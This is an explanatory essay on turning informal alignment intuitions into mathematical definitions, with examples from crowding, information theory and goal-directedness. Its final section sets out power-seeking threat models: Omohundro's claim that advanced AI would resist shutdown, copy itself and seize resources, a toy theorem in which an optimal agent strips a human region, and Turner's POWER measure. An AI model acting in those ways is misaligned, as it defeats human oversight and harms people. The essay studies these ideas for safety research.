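# Formalizing informal alignment intuitions into mathematical models

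## The steps from an intuition to a mathematical model

Formalization replaces an idea stated in ordinary words with mathematical objects and definitions from which one can prove consequences. Economics and computer science depend on it, as does part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much alignment theory began as sentences such as "capable agents will seek power" or "a safe AI would let us switch it off". Such sentences can be persuasive without specifying what a term like "power" means, which agents they cover or what would refute them. Researchers have since turned several of them into definitions and theorems, which takes judgment about what to define as well as skill with proofs.

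Barnett, who interviewed eleven researchers for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, points out that writing an informal model as mathematics or code forces a person to define each term and use it consistently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI, argued in *MIRI's Approach* that without a formal understanding, researchers may miss holes in their reasoning and be unable to tell whether they are making progress.

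MIRI also wanted more confidence than testing can give. Its example is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would never have revealed this, and neither would a proof about a mathematical model of the board that left them out. A theorem about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model includes what matters there.

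Richard Bellman (1961) wrote that constructing a precise mathematical statement of a verbal problem is "itself a problem of major difficulty". Bellman was the mathematician who developed dynamic programming, a method for solving problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

### Six steps

Philosophers have studied this replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one under the name "explication", which Rudolf Carnap gave it in the 1940s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the word "planet" as a simple example. Astronomers had no binding definition until 2006, and newly discovered objects orbiting the Sun left them unsure what to call a planet. That year, the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This left eight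 planets, with Pluto no longer among them.

Carnap's standards allow a definition of "planet" to exclude Pluto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, they require a good replacement to be exact, to resemble the old concept in most of its intended uses, to be fruitful in further theory, and to be as simple as the other three requirements allow. Resemblance can give way to fruitfulness, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish because doing so served biology. On this view no replacement is the correct one, though one may suit a purpose better than another.

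Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear once the words are made more precise. His reply is less helpful in alignment, because the fear that an AI system might resist being switched off does not come from vague wording. A theorem about "power" offers little reassurance if its definition does not match the kind of power people were worried about.

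No step-by-step procedure for explication is both detailed and widely accepted, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For building mathematical models, a serviceable version runs as follows:

1. Gather examples of the informal idea, including cases where it clearly does not apply.
2. Decide which aspect of the idea matters for the purpose.
3. Choose a formalism, meaning the kind of mathematical object that will represent the idea, such as a decision process, a utility function or a probability distribution.
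4. Write the definition.
5. Prove consequences.
6. Check the consequences against the examples and the intended use.

People rarely go through these steps once and in order. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) follows an imaginary class as it tries to define a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Counterexamples keep turning up, and the class responds by revising the proof, the theorem and the definition together. Coumans and Consoli's *Definitions in practice* (2023) calls the book the most prominent account of how definitions come about.

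### Crowding in a hall

Two arrangements of ten people in a hall 20 metres long and 10 metres wide illustrate the intuition behind the word "crowded". In the first, they stand in two rows of five, with 4 metres between neighbours in a row and 5 metres between the rows. In the second, they huddle in a corner in two rows of five, with half a metre between neighbours and between the rows. Most people would call only the second arrangement crowded.

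*Methods for measuring pedestrian density, flow, speed and direction with minimal scatter* (Steffen and Seyfried, 2009) gives persons per area as the standard definition of pedestrian density. Ten people in 200 square metres have a density of 0.05 per square metre in both arrangements, because moving people about inside the area changes neither the count nor the area. The measure is therefore suitable for deciding how many people a building may hold, but not for finding out how the people feel. A rectangle of 2.5 square metres around the huddle gives 4 people per square metre, eighty times the earlier figure, but this result depends on where the rectangle is drawn. Steffen and Seyfried note that the density jumps as the area shifts, and that the jumps are large when the area is small.

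Suppose instead that "crowded" means a short average distance to the nearest person. The spread-out group scores 4 metres and the huddle half a metre, so the definition gets both examples right, but it gives strange results in other cases. If an eleventh person walks in and stands 15 metres from the huddle, the average rises from 0.5 to about 1.8 metres, so by this definition the hall has become much less crowded because someone entered it. If the ten people instead stand as five couples, each in its own part of the hall with half a metre between partners, they score the same as the huddle. The definition is ad hoc because it fits the two original examples but nobody has an argument for why it should fit new ones. Barnett's interviewees warned against such theories and recommended collecting many examples.

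The ecologist Monte Lloyd met the same problem with centipedes. Lloyd (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled going to Oxford in 1957 to study the patchy distribution of small animals in forest litter. The obvious question was what differences in habitat mattered to the centipedes, and on a wet afternoon in the woods Lloyd gave up on answering it. One thing was measurable and surely important to a centipede, namely how many other centipedes were close by. So Lloyd divided the ground into equal plots and asked how many others share a plot with the average individual. If *m* is the mean number of animals per plot and σ² is the variance, a measure of how unevenly the plots are filled, the answer is

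*m* + σ²/*m* − 1.

Each of the *x* animals in a plot has *x* − 1 companions, so the average number of companions per animal is the sum of *x*(*x* − 1) over all plots, divided by the total number of animals. Substituting σ² + *m*² for the mean of *x*² gives the formula.

If we divide the hall into ten plots of 4 by 5 metres, the mean is one person per plot in every arrangement of the ten, but the variance is 0 for the spread-out group, 1 for the five couples and 9 for the huddle. Lloyd's "mean crowding" is then 0, 1 and 9, which is the number of companions each person has. The score now distinguishes the couples from the huddle. The eleventh person still lowers the huddle's score, though only from 9 to about 8.2. Wade, Fitzpatrick and Lively (2018), in *50-year anniversary of Lloyd's "mean crowding"*, value the measure because it captures density as an individual experiences it.

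Someone still has to choose the size of the plots, and with small groups that choice can ruin the result. In *Methods of density estimation for pedestrians moving in small groups* (2022), Mullick, Appert-Rolland and colleagues used their film of two groups of 18 or 19 volunteers crossing a sports hall at various angles to measure the density around one walker at each moment. They needed small plots to capture the walker's immediate surroundings. But in a plot small enough to hold only one person, that person is always the walker, so the density along the walker's path is always one divided by the plot's area, which grows without limit as the plot shrinks. If the walker isn't counted, the density is always zero.

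Mullick and colleagues turned to Voronoi cells to measure density. A walker's Voronoi cell is the floor closer to that walker than to anyone else, and the density is one divided by the cell's area. This measure adapts to the distance between people, but it needed a further correction because a walker at the edge of the group may have an infinite cell. They concluded that no strict definition of density exists at this scale, and that whichever measure a researcher plots is in effect a hypothesis about the cue that walkers respond to. For instance, walkers might respond only to people in front of them.

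If a definition is a hypothesis, some of the checking has to happen outside mathematics. But Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard to see how experiments would help research on the mathematics of agents. Altair describes this research as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and says the field is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. A commenter replied that experiments are what connect a framework to reality, and that both humans and current AI models are available to test. The crowding example supports the commenter. Thought alone was enough to find the problem with the five couples, but it could not have established what walkers pay attention to.

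### Two skills

Mathematicians often call students "mathematically mature", but the phrase is loose. Braun (2019), in *Precise Definitions of Mathematical Maturity*, complains that it lumps together technical skill, habits of investigation, persistence and understanding. Ako Aotearoa's *Mathematical maturity*, which surveyed professional mathematicians, found it too nebulous to be useful in teaching. For the alignment cases, it is enough to define mathematical maturity as ease with abstract definitions and proofs, including the ability to read, write and check them without step-by-step guidance. Choice of formalism is a separate skill, that of judging which objects and definitions will capture the part of an idea that matters. The curriculum guide that Braun recommends also separates the two, with one goal for modelling the essential features of a complex situation and another for making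 rigorous arguments.

Gathering examples depends mostly on knowing the subject. Deciding which aspect matters and picking the kind of mathematical object take skill in choosing a formalism, while proving consequences takes mathematical maturity. Writing the definition takes both, as does the final check, which requires working out what the definition implies for an example and then judging whether the definition or the intuition is at fault for any mismatch. Pritsker, Watters and Wolfe (1968), in *Mathematical Formulation*, likened formulating a model to engineering design, which needs close knowledge of the problem and the ability to find new approaches.

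The hard part for Lloyd was working out what to count. After that, the formula took an evening. Lloyd then had no idea how to calculate a standard error for the new measure, so a colleague, P. H. Leslie, helped.

Carnap's own work has an example of the opposite kind, where a skilled logician went wrong in the choice of meaning. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they can mean that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or that the evidence has made it more probable than before. A positive test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20 confirms the disease only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. The paradox disappears when the two meanings are separated, because some of the assumptions are about the first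 and some about the second. Carnap drew the distinction clearly in 1962 and admitted that he had blurred it in parts of his 1950 book.

Two anecdotes cannot show that the skills are separate in general, but they make it reasonable to ask whether mathematical maturity can be trained, and how. They also make it reasonable to ask whether choosing a formalism is a separate and rarer skill, or what mathematical maturity becomes with practice. Barnett suggests that studying mathematics helps people learn to formalize, but this is open to dispute. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) says that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much less good at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out.

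### The objects that the alignment cases use

Most of the alignment cases start from a few standard objects. A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that acts over time. At each step, the agent is in one of a set of states and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a numerical reward. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards count for less in that total because each reward is multiplied by a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

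A cleaning robot stands in a doorway. The room on the left yields a reward of 1 at every step, forever. The room on the right yields 5 once, after which the battery dies and every later reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, the left room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy goes left. With the same rewards but γ = 0.5, the left room is worth only 2, so the best policy goes right.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent prefers actions with higher expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss between outcomes with utilities 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would prefer a certain outcome with utility 6. The discounted total of rewards in an MDP is a utility function whose outcomes are whole histories. A utility function need not split into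 a reward for each step, which gives the modeller more freedom.

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible value of some quantity, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. Each toss has an even chance of heads, but the tosses are not independent. If the first lands heads, the coin is more likely to be the 90% one, so the chance of a second head rises to 82%. If the person knows which coin they drew, the first result doesn't change the probability of heads on the second toss. The tosses are conditionally independent given the coin, meaning that for each coin the probability of any pair of results is the product of the two separate probabilities. The identity of the coin is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity used in a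 model to explain observations.

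## What makes a definition the right one: the case of information

When someone draws an unidentified coin from the bag and tosses it twice, the first result gives some information about the second. Measuring how much requires a definition of information, and there are several. In *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of agents and concepts, compares two of them to explain why some definitions work in new situations and others fail.

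### Two measures of information

The first candidate is the square of Karl Pearson's correlation coefficient. For two variables *X* and *Y* it is

ρ² = (E[*XY*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*])² / (Var(*X*) Var(*Y*)),

where E is the probability-weighted average and Var is the variance. Wentworth lists the reasons someone might give for using it. If the variables carry no information about each other, ρ² is 0. If ρ² is 1, one variable tells us everything about the other. The measure is symmetric, so *X* tells us as much about *Y* as *Y* does about *X*, and it is easy to calculate.

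The second candidate, mutual information, builds on the definition of entropy in Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). The entropy H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*) measures in bits how uncertain *X* is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*:

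I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X*|*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

For the two coin tosses, ρ² is about 0.41 and the mutual information is about 0.32 bits. Both fall to 0 for someone who knows which coin it is, so the two measures give similar results here.

Correlation and mutual information differ in an even simpler case. Let *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let *Y* be *X*². The averages of *X* and *XY* = *X*³ are both 0, so the correlation is 0, even though *X* completely determines *Y*. Since *Y* is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3, its entropy is about 0.92 bits. Learning *X* removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is also about 0.92 bits. *Y* gives information about *X* too, because *Y* = 0 means that *X* is 0, and *Y* = 1 rules that out.

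Wentworth shows why this matters with an invented story about Bell Telephone. Its engineers are building a secure system for the military and want the signal *Y* that outsiders can see to contain no information about the secret message *X*. They make the correlation between *X* and *Y* zero, but the enemy reads the messages anyway. The engineers could patch the system by requiring that *X*², sin *Y* and other functions be uncorrelated as well. One commenter pointed out that requiring zero correlation between every function of *X* and every function of *Y* would mean requiring zero mutual information.

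### What "ad hoc" means

Wentworth argues that the reasons for using ρ² support many other formulas equally well. One is the squared correlation of e^*X* and e^*Y*, which is also 0 when there is no information, reaches 1 only when one variable determines the other, and is symmetric. Yet for *Y* = *X*² it is about 0.07, while ρ² is 0, and the reasons give no basis for choosing between the two numbers. The engineers also relied on zero correlation meaning no information, but their reasons included only the converse, that no information means zero correlation.

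The argument for mutual information is much more restrictive. I(*X*;*Y*) is the average number of bits a sender saves when communicating *X* to someone who already knows *Y*. Apart from a couple of approximations, this description completely determines the formula.

Wentworth takes an analogy from Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, in which the intuitive arguments are a set of equations and the definition is their solution. If the equations have exactly one solution and the concept satisfies them, that solution must be the concept, and whatever else is true of the concept will be true of the definition. If an expected property then fails to hold, the expectation was wrong. But if the equations have many solutions, the concept could be any of them. A researcher who just picks one has what Wentworth calls an "ad hoc" definition, like the average distance to the nearest person as a measure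 of crowding.

A definition with gaps may work well enough until someone has a reason to look for them. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. The enemy's codebreakers are, in effect, searching for cases where the correlation is zero but the information is not.

Shannon gave an argument for entropy that fits the analogy well. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* lists three requirements for a measure H of uncertainty:

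1. H changes continuously with the probabilities.
2. When all outcomes are equally likely, H grows with the number of outcomes.
3. If we split a choice into two stages, H for the whole is H for the first stage plus the average H for the second.

We can choose among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 by tossing a fair coin and, half of the time, making a further choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The two stages give 1 + ½ × 0.92 = 1.46 bits, the same as applying the entropy formula directly to the three outcomes. Shannon proved that only −Σ *p* log *p*, multiplied by any positive constant, meets all three requirements.

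The third requirement, that direct and staged calculations agree, is needed to rule out other formulas. The formula −log₂ Σ *p*² meets the first two requirements, but for the same three outcomes it gives 1.36 directly and 1.42 in stages. Someone who saw no need for the two answers to agree would have no reason to prefer entropy, because a uniqueness theorem is persuasive only to people who accept its requirements.

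Shannon called the theorem unnecessary for the theory and wrote that "the real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." One implication is that when a source with an entropy of *H* bits per symbol produces a long message of *N* symbols, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^(*HN*) sequences, so roughly *HN* bits are enough to identify the one that occurred. Wentworth agrees that theorems and repeated use will show in the long run whether a definition is robust. But nobody can try infinitely many candidates, so an argument that singles one out helps researchers choose where to start.

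Whether a definition is the right one is a separate question from whether it is rigorous. A commenter gave the infinitesimals of Newton and Leibniz as an example of an ad hoc definition. To find the slope of *x*², one divides the change in *x*² by d*x*, an infinitely small change in *x*, to get 2*x* + d*x*, and then drops the d*x*. Nobody could say exactly what d*x* was, and later mathematicians replaced it with limits. With limits, the slope is 2*x* because the ratio gets as close to 2*x* as we like when the change in *x* is small enough. Wentworth replied that infinitesimals were, at least at first, less ad hoc than limits, because what counts is how well a definition matches the intuitive concept. Abraham Robinson gave infinitesimals a rigorous foundation in the 1960s. Squared correlation, by contrast, is rigorous but is the wrong measure of information.

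### Objections

Another commenter asked why an intuition should single out one definition. Wentworth answered that it might single out a whole set, just as the equation of a sphere specifies many points, and that the definition should then match the set. It is a mistake to have a circle in mind, give arguments that only support the sphere, and then pick some circle on it.

A commenter also questioned variance, the average *squared* distance from the mean, because they could see no reason for the squaring except that it makes calculation easier. Others replied that if two variables are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. A random step of +1 or −1 has a variance of 1, and two independent steps together have a variance of 2. The average unsquared distance from the mean is 1 for a single step and still 1 for the two together. When we add up many independent copies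 of a variable, the central limit theorem also gives a bell curve that depends only on the mean and the variance. These are good reasons to use variance to study sums, but they do not make it the right measure of spread for every purpose.

The most damaging objection to mutual information is that it ignores limits on computation. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output. For a random number *X*, the values hash(*X*) and hash(*X* + 1) have a great deal of mutual information, but without *X* no one with limited computing power can find or exploit the link. Mutual information therefore counts information that people cannot use, along with the usable information that correlation misses. A defender replied that mutual information determines how fast one can send messages through a noisy channel. The critic answered that a channel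 that hashes its input has perfect mutual information but is still fairly useless for sending messages.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a measure, epiplexity, for observers with limited computing power. Such an observer cannot tell the output of a strong pseudorandom generator from true randomness without the secret seed. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that the observer can extract from data. More exactly, it is the information contained in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation.

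Mutual information is a cautious measure for the engineers at Bell. If it is zero, even an enemy with unlimited computers learns nothing. The engineers may not need that much security, since modern encryption relies on computations that are too hard to carry out. But ignoring limits on computation would be a serious error for someone who wanted to know what an agent could learn from its observations.

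Mutual information also ignores how close a guess is to the true value. Learning whether a number from 1 to 10 is odd or even provides 1 bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5, but the second fact is usually more useful. Wentworth thought this was because of how the world works, and that the measure didn't need to change. Far more things depend on the rough height of a wall than on whether it is an odd number of bricks tall. The critic who gave the hash example imagined detailed microscope images of one brick, stored on hard drives on the moon. Most of the information about the wall that is stored far from it would then concern that brick, which is irrelevant to someone choosing a ladder. Wentworth answered that what matters is how many different places hold the information, and the images are in only one.

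Wentworth reused the example in *Why Agent Foundations?*, this time with a device that leaks radio signals. A commenter objected that no one can confirm that mutual information is zero. Two fair coins, tossed three times each, might both land heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those frequencies is 0.92 bits, though the true figure is 0. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems come from definitions that fail to generalize, and that small errors are harmless. If a stand-in for a utility function is never off by more than 1, the option it ranks highest has a true utility at most 2 below that of the best option, because the stand-in can overrate the first by at most 1 and underrate the second by at most 1.

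The commenter was not satisfied, since a finite sample from a physical device does not guarantee even an approximate answer. Another reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* distinguished two ways the engineers could fail. They might overlook how an enemy could exploit a signal they know about, or they might not know about a signal at all, such as the vibrations of the electronics. The right definition protects them only against the first failure, though it may help them look for unknown signals. Wentworth called this basically right. This claim is more modest than the Bell story suggests, and it fits the case of the evolved circuit that picked up radio waves, where the problem was something missing from the model.

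### Shimi's two traps

Wentworth wrote about ad hoc definitions after criticizing one of Shimi's. Shimi, who has a PhD in theoretical computer science, was working on deconfusing goal-directedness. Deconfusing a concept means making it clear enough to reason with, whether or not the result is mathematical.

Shimi wanted to judge how goal-directed a program is from its behaviour alone. For each possible goal, he proposed four numbers that measure how complex the goal is, how often the program reaches it across many environments, how quickly it does so compared with the best possible policy, and how well the goal explains the program's actions. He called these numbers, together with a comparison against simpler explanations, "sufficient statistics", a term for quantities that summarize everything in the data relevant to a question.

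Wentworth objected that Shimi had given no argument that nothing else was relevant, and that the formulas were arbitrary. The fourth number used the values that a trained agent assigns to actions. At each step, it took the difference between the value of the best action and the value of the chosen one, then divided it by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the program chooses one worth 8, the shortfall is 0.2. Adding 90 to every value doesn't change which actions the agent prefers, or by how much, but it lowers the shortfall to 0.02, so the same behaviour and goal get a different score.

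Shimi agreed after a private conversation and began looking for arguments that would leave only one solution. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) later took a different approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measuring how well we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for seeking cheese, and one that always makes the uniquely best move gets the highest.

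Looking back, Shimi described two traps. One is to rush to a formula out of discomfort with vague discussion and then study the formula instead of the idea. The other is to judge the formula by pure mathematics' standards of complexity, elegance and generality. An elegant model is worse if it loses a crucial detail, and there is little point in extending a definition to exotic spaces that will never come up.

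Shimi claimed that most useful formalizations in alignment need only mathematics that an undergraduate could learn, such as graphs, probability distributions, and some geometry and analysis. He named infra-Bayesianism as a possible exception. This is Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. It uses measure theory and functional analysis, and Shimi wasn't sure whether simpler mathematics would have been enough. He added that advanced mathematics can be crucial for studying a definition once someone has it, just as number theorists use complex analysis to study simple statements about whole numbers.

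One of Shimi's remedies, which he learned from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, is to keep ideas informal until they settle into a formal shape. Pure mathematicians sometimes work this way too. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh recalls working out much of the theory of "hyperspherical varieties" with colleagues before they had a definition. They had plenty of examples, ways of making new ones, and a list of properties that every example should have. The five defining axioms came later, and were less intuitive but much easier to explain to outsiders. Shimi also recommends imagining that the formula has already failed and asking where. But he encourages philosophers and most social scientists, who are less tempted by formulas, to build more models.

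Another remedy, which Shimi credits to Wentworth, is to formalize a concept for one application at a time and unify the results afterwards. Wentworth added that this requires several applications from the start, and he would not generally expect a good result from fewer than three. He compared the method to triangulating a point on a map, and he looks for applications that feel as different from one another as possible. Mutual information meets this standard because it has uses in compressing messages, sending them through noisy channels and keeping them secret. Shimi published his four numbers before working through any application of them.

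### "Proper" definitions in mathematics

The philosopher Jamie Tappenden observes in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* that mathematicians often look for the "right" or "proper" definition of something and consider finding it a significant advance in knowledge.

Prime numbers are his most familiar example. The school definition of a prime is a number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Under another definition, a number above 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. 6 fails this test because it divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9. The two definitions pick out the same primes among the ordinary whole numbers, so no example there could show which is better.

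The two definitions are no longer equivalent when mathematicians extend the number system to include numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. In this system, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 still cannot be broken into smaller factors, but it divides the second product without dividing either of its factors, so it is prime by the school definition but not by the other. Algebraic number theorists gave the word "prime" to the second definition and called numbers that meet the first "irreducible". Tappenden explains that they did this because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on the second.

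This is a different kind of support from a uniqueness argument, and closer to what Shannon had in mind. It also takes a long time to get. Number theorists could choose between the definitions because they had many results to explain. Alignment researchers have nothing comparable yet, but they can still look for relations between concepts. In the discussion of *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth argued that we trust the physicist's definition of force largely because force equals mass times acceleration so reliably.

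A definition that looks promising can also fail because almost nothing satisfies it. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010) calls a prime *p* "special" if *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 are also prime. The only special prime is 3, because one of *p*, *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 is always divisible by 3.

### Tests for a definition

These examples suggest six questions to ask of a proposed definition. Finding a definition that does well on them is harder than asking them, and may or may not take a distinct skill.

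1. Does it give the right answer in the clear cases, including those where the idea does not apply?
2. Is there an argument for every choice in the formula, or would an equally plausible formula, or a harmless change such as adding a constant, give a different answer?
3. Does it work in at least three uses that have little in common?
4. Is it free of triviality, so that it neither covers almost nothing nor covers almost everything?
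5. Do significant results follow from it, including some that nobody had in mind when choosing it?
6. Where it departs from the intuition, in which direction does it err, and can the intended use tolerate that error?

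## Power-seeking: defining power and proving the first theorems

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even if its designers never intended it, because staying on and gaining computing power would help it win more games. Omohundro expected such "drives" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

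Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis". Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can pursue an intermediate goal without one, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

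Other writers started from similar premises and reached the opposite conclusion. Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal, so intelligent systems will tend to behave ethically. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. The disagreement was hard to settle informally because nobody had defined "resource" or said how wide a "wide range" of goals had to be.

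### A model of resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) was the first attempt to formalize power-seeking. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. The agent has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions at every step. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states, and the agent follows the best plan its resources allow.

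An agent is "indifferent" to a region if all of the region's possible states have the same utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether such an agent would leave the region alone, since humans might live there. Their main theorem is that if the agent can get more utility elsewhere with resources from the region than without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. The theorem counts only extraction that yields at least as many resources as it uses.

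They illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe". The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1. Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region, which starts as 000, and is indifferent to the human region. With only its own bits, the agent can burn one to change another and finish with a single 1. If it burns all three human bits, it finishes with three 1s, so every optimal plan burns them. Even if the agent placed some value on keeping the human region unchanged, it would still interfere unless that value was at least 2, the difference between three 1s and one.

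In answer to Waser, the agent in the model trades with humans only while trade brings in more resources than force would. Plentiful resources elsewhere do not protect the human region, because the agent can take both. For Tipler's argument to hold, stripping the region would have to use more resources than it yields.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their theorems "not mathematically difficult" and expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They wanted to find a formal notion that captured the argument. The theorems follow largely from defining a resource as something that makes more actions available, since extra actions can never hurt an agent that plans perfectly.

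The theorem does not cover two parts of the informal claim. It applies to one utility function at a time and assumes that the region's resources are useful for that function, so it does not show how many goals make them useful. Survival is also hard to represent, because the agent isn't located in any region. The modeller can stipulate that the agent has no effective actions in certain states, which amounts to death, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this kind of solution "somewhat ad hoc".

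### Power as attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does not model resources at all. Alexander Turner was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and the paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It adopts a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power because it helps with many goals, and a prisoner in chains has little power because most goals are out of reach.

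In an MDP, a reward function can stand for a goal. The ability to achieve it from a state *s* is then *V*(*s*), the expected discounted total reward that the best policy collects from *s* onwards. Averaging *V*(*s*) over a probability distribution of reward functions gives the ability to achieve goals in general. Turner and colleagues adjusted this average to get a measure they call POWER:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

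Here γ is the discount, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and collects that reward whatever it does. The remaining rewards arrive at least one step later, so they all carry a factor of γ, which dividing by γ removes. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into a weighted average per step. Otherwise, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, but it contributes 1 to POWER in both cases.

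Turner and colleagues proved that POWER has three properties they wanted:

1. It changes continuously with γ, all the way from 0 to 1.
2. It is never higher than the average reward of the best state, and it reaches that maximum if the agent can get to any state in one step and stay there.
3. If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.99 the difference is at most 0.01, because a patient agent loses almost nothing by making a move it can undo.

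In *Math That Clicks*, Turner recommends uniqueness proofs like Shannon's where they are possible, but POWER is not the only formula with these three properties. A version that used the discount halfway between γ and 1 would also have them. The case for the formula therefore rests on the reasons for its parts, which are fairly good. Adding a constant to every reward raises the POWER of all states equally, so comparisons between states stay the same, whereas a similar change upset comparisons under Shimi's measure of goal-directedness. Multiplying one reward function by 100 is more of a problem, because the agent's best policy for that goal stays the same but the goal counts 100 times as much in the average.

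POWER depends even more on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution contains only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

### Three end states

Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which puts it in state A forever, or drive into a corridor. From the corridor, it must enter room B or room C and then stay there. The rewards of all the states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

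When the robot is off, it has no choices, so the POWER of A is the average of a single random reward, 1/2. From the corridor, the robot can pick the better of two rooms, so the corridor's POWER is the average of the larger of two random rewards. The chance that both rewards are below *x* is *x*², so this average is the integral of 1 − *x*² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Turner and colleagues say that one action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER, so driving into the corridor is power-seeking compared with switching off.

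Whether it is also the best action depends on the goal. If the robot discounts very little, only the final state matters, and switching off is best only when A has the highest of the three rewards. Each state is equally likely to have the highest, so the corridor is optimal with probability 2/3. (The average attainable reward is also 2/3, but that is a coincidence of the uniform distribution.) With more discounting, the reward for passing through the corridor also counts, and the probability is 1/2 + γ/6. This gives 1/2 for a robot that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) and 0.65 for γ = 0.9.

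With ten rooms off the corridor instead of two, a patient robot would choose the corridor with probability 10/11.

Seeking more POWER can also be suboptimal for most goals. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner imagined being able to teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Taking an extra step to upgrade the teleporter to reach that spot would increase one's power, but for most destinations it is better to go straight there. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can raise it, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how many goals it is optimal for.

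### Empowerment, a rival measure

An older measure, empowerment, needs no reward functions. It is the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the state it observes *n* steps later. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The robot in the corridor can reach two rooms, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, and once it is off, it has 0 bits. Both measures therefore rank the corridor above A.

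Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose *n*, and that the choice ignores how much weight the agent gives to the future. In one of their examples, empowerment depends on whether *n* is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as *n* grows.

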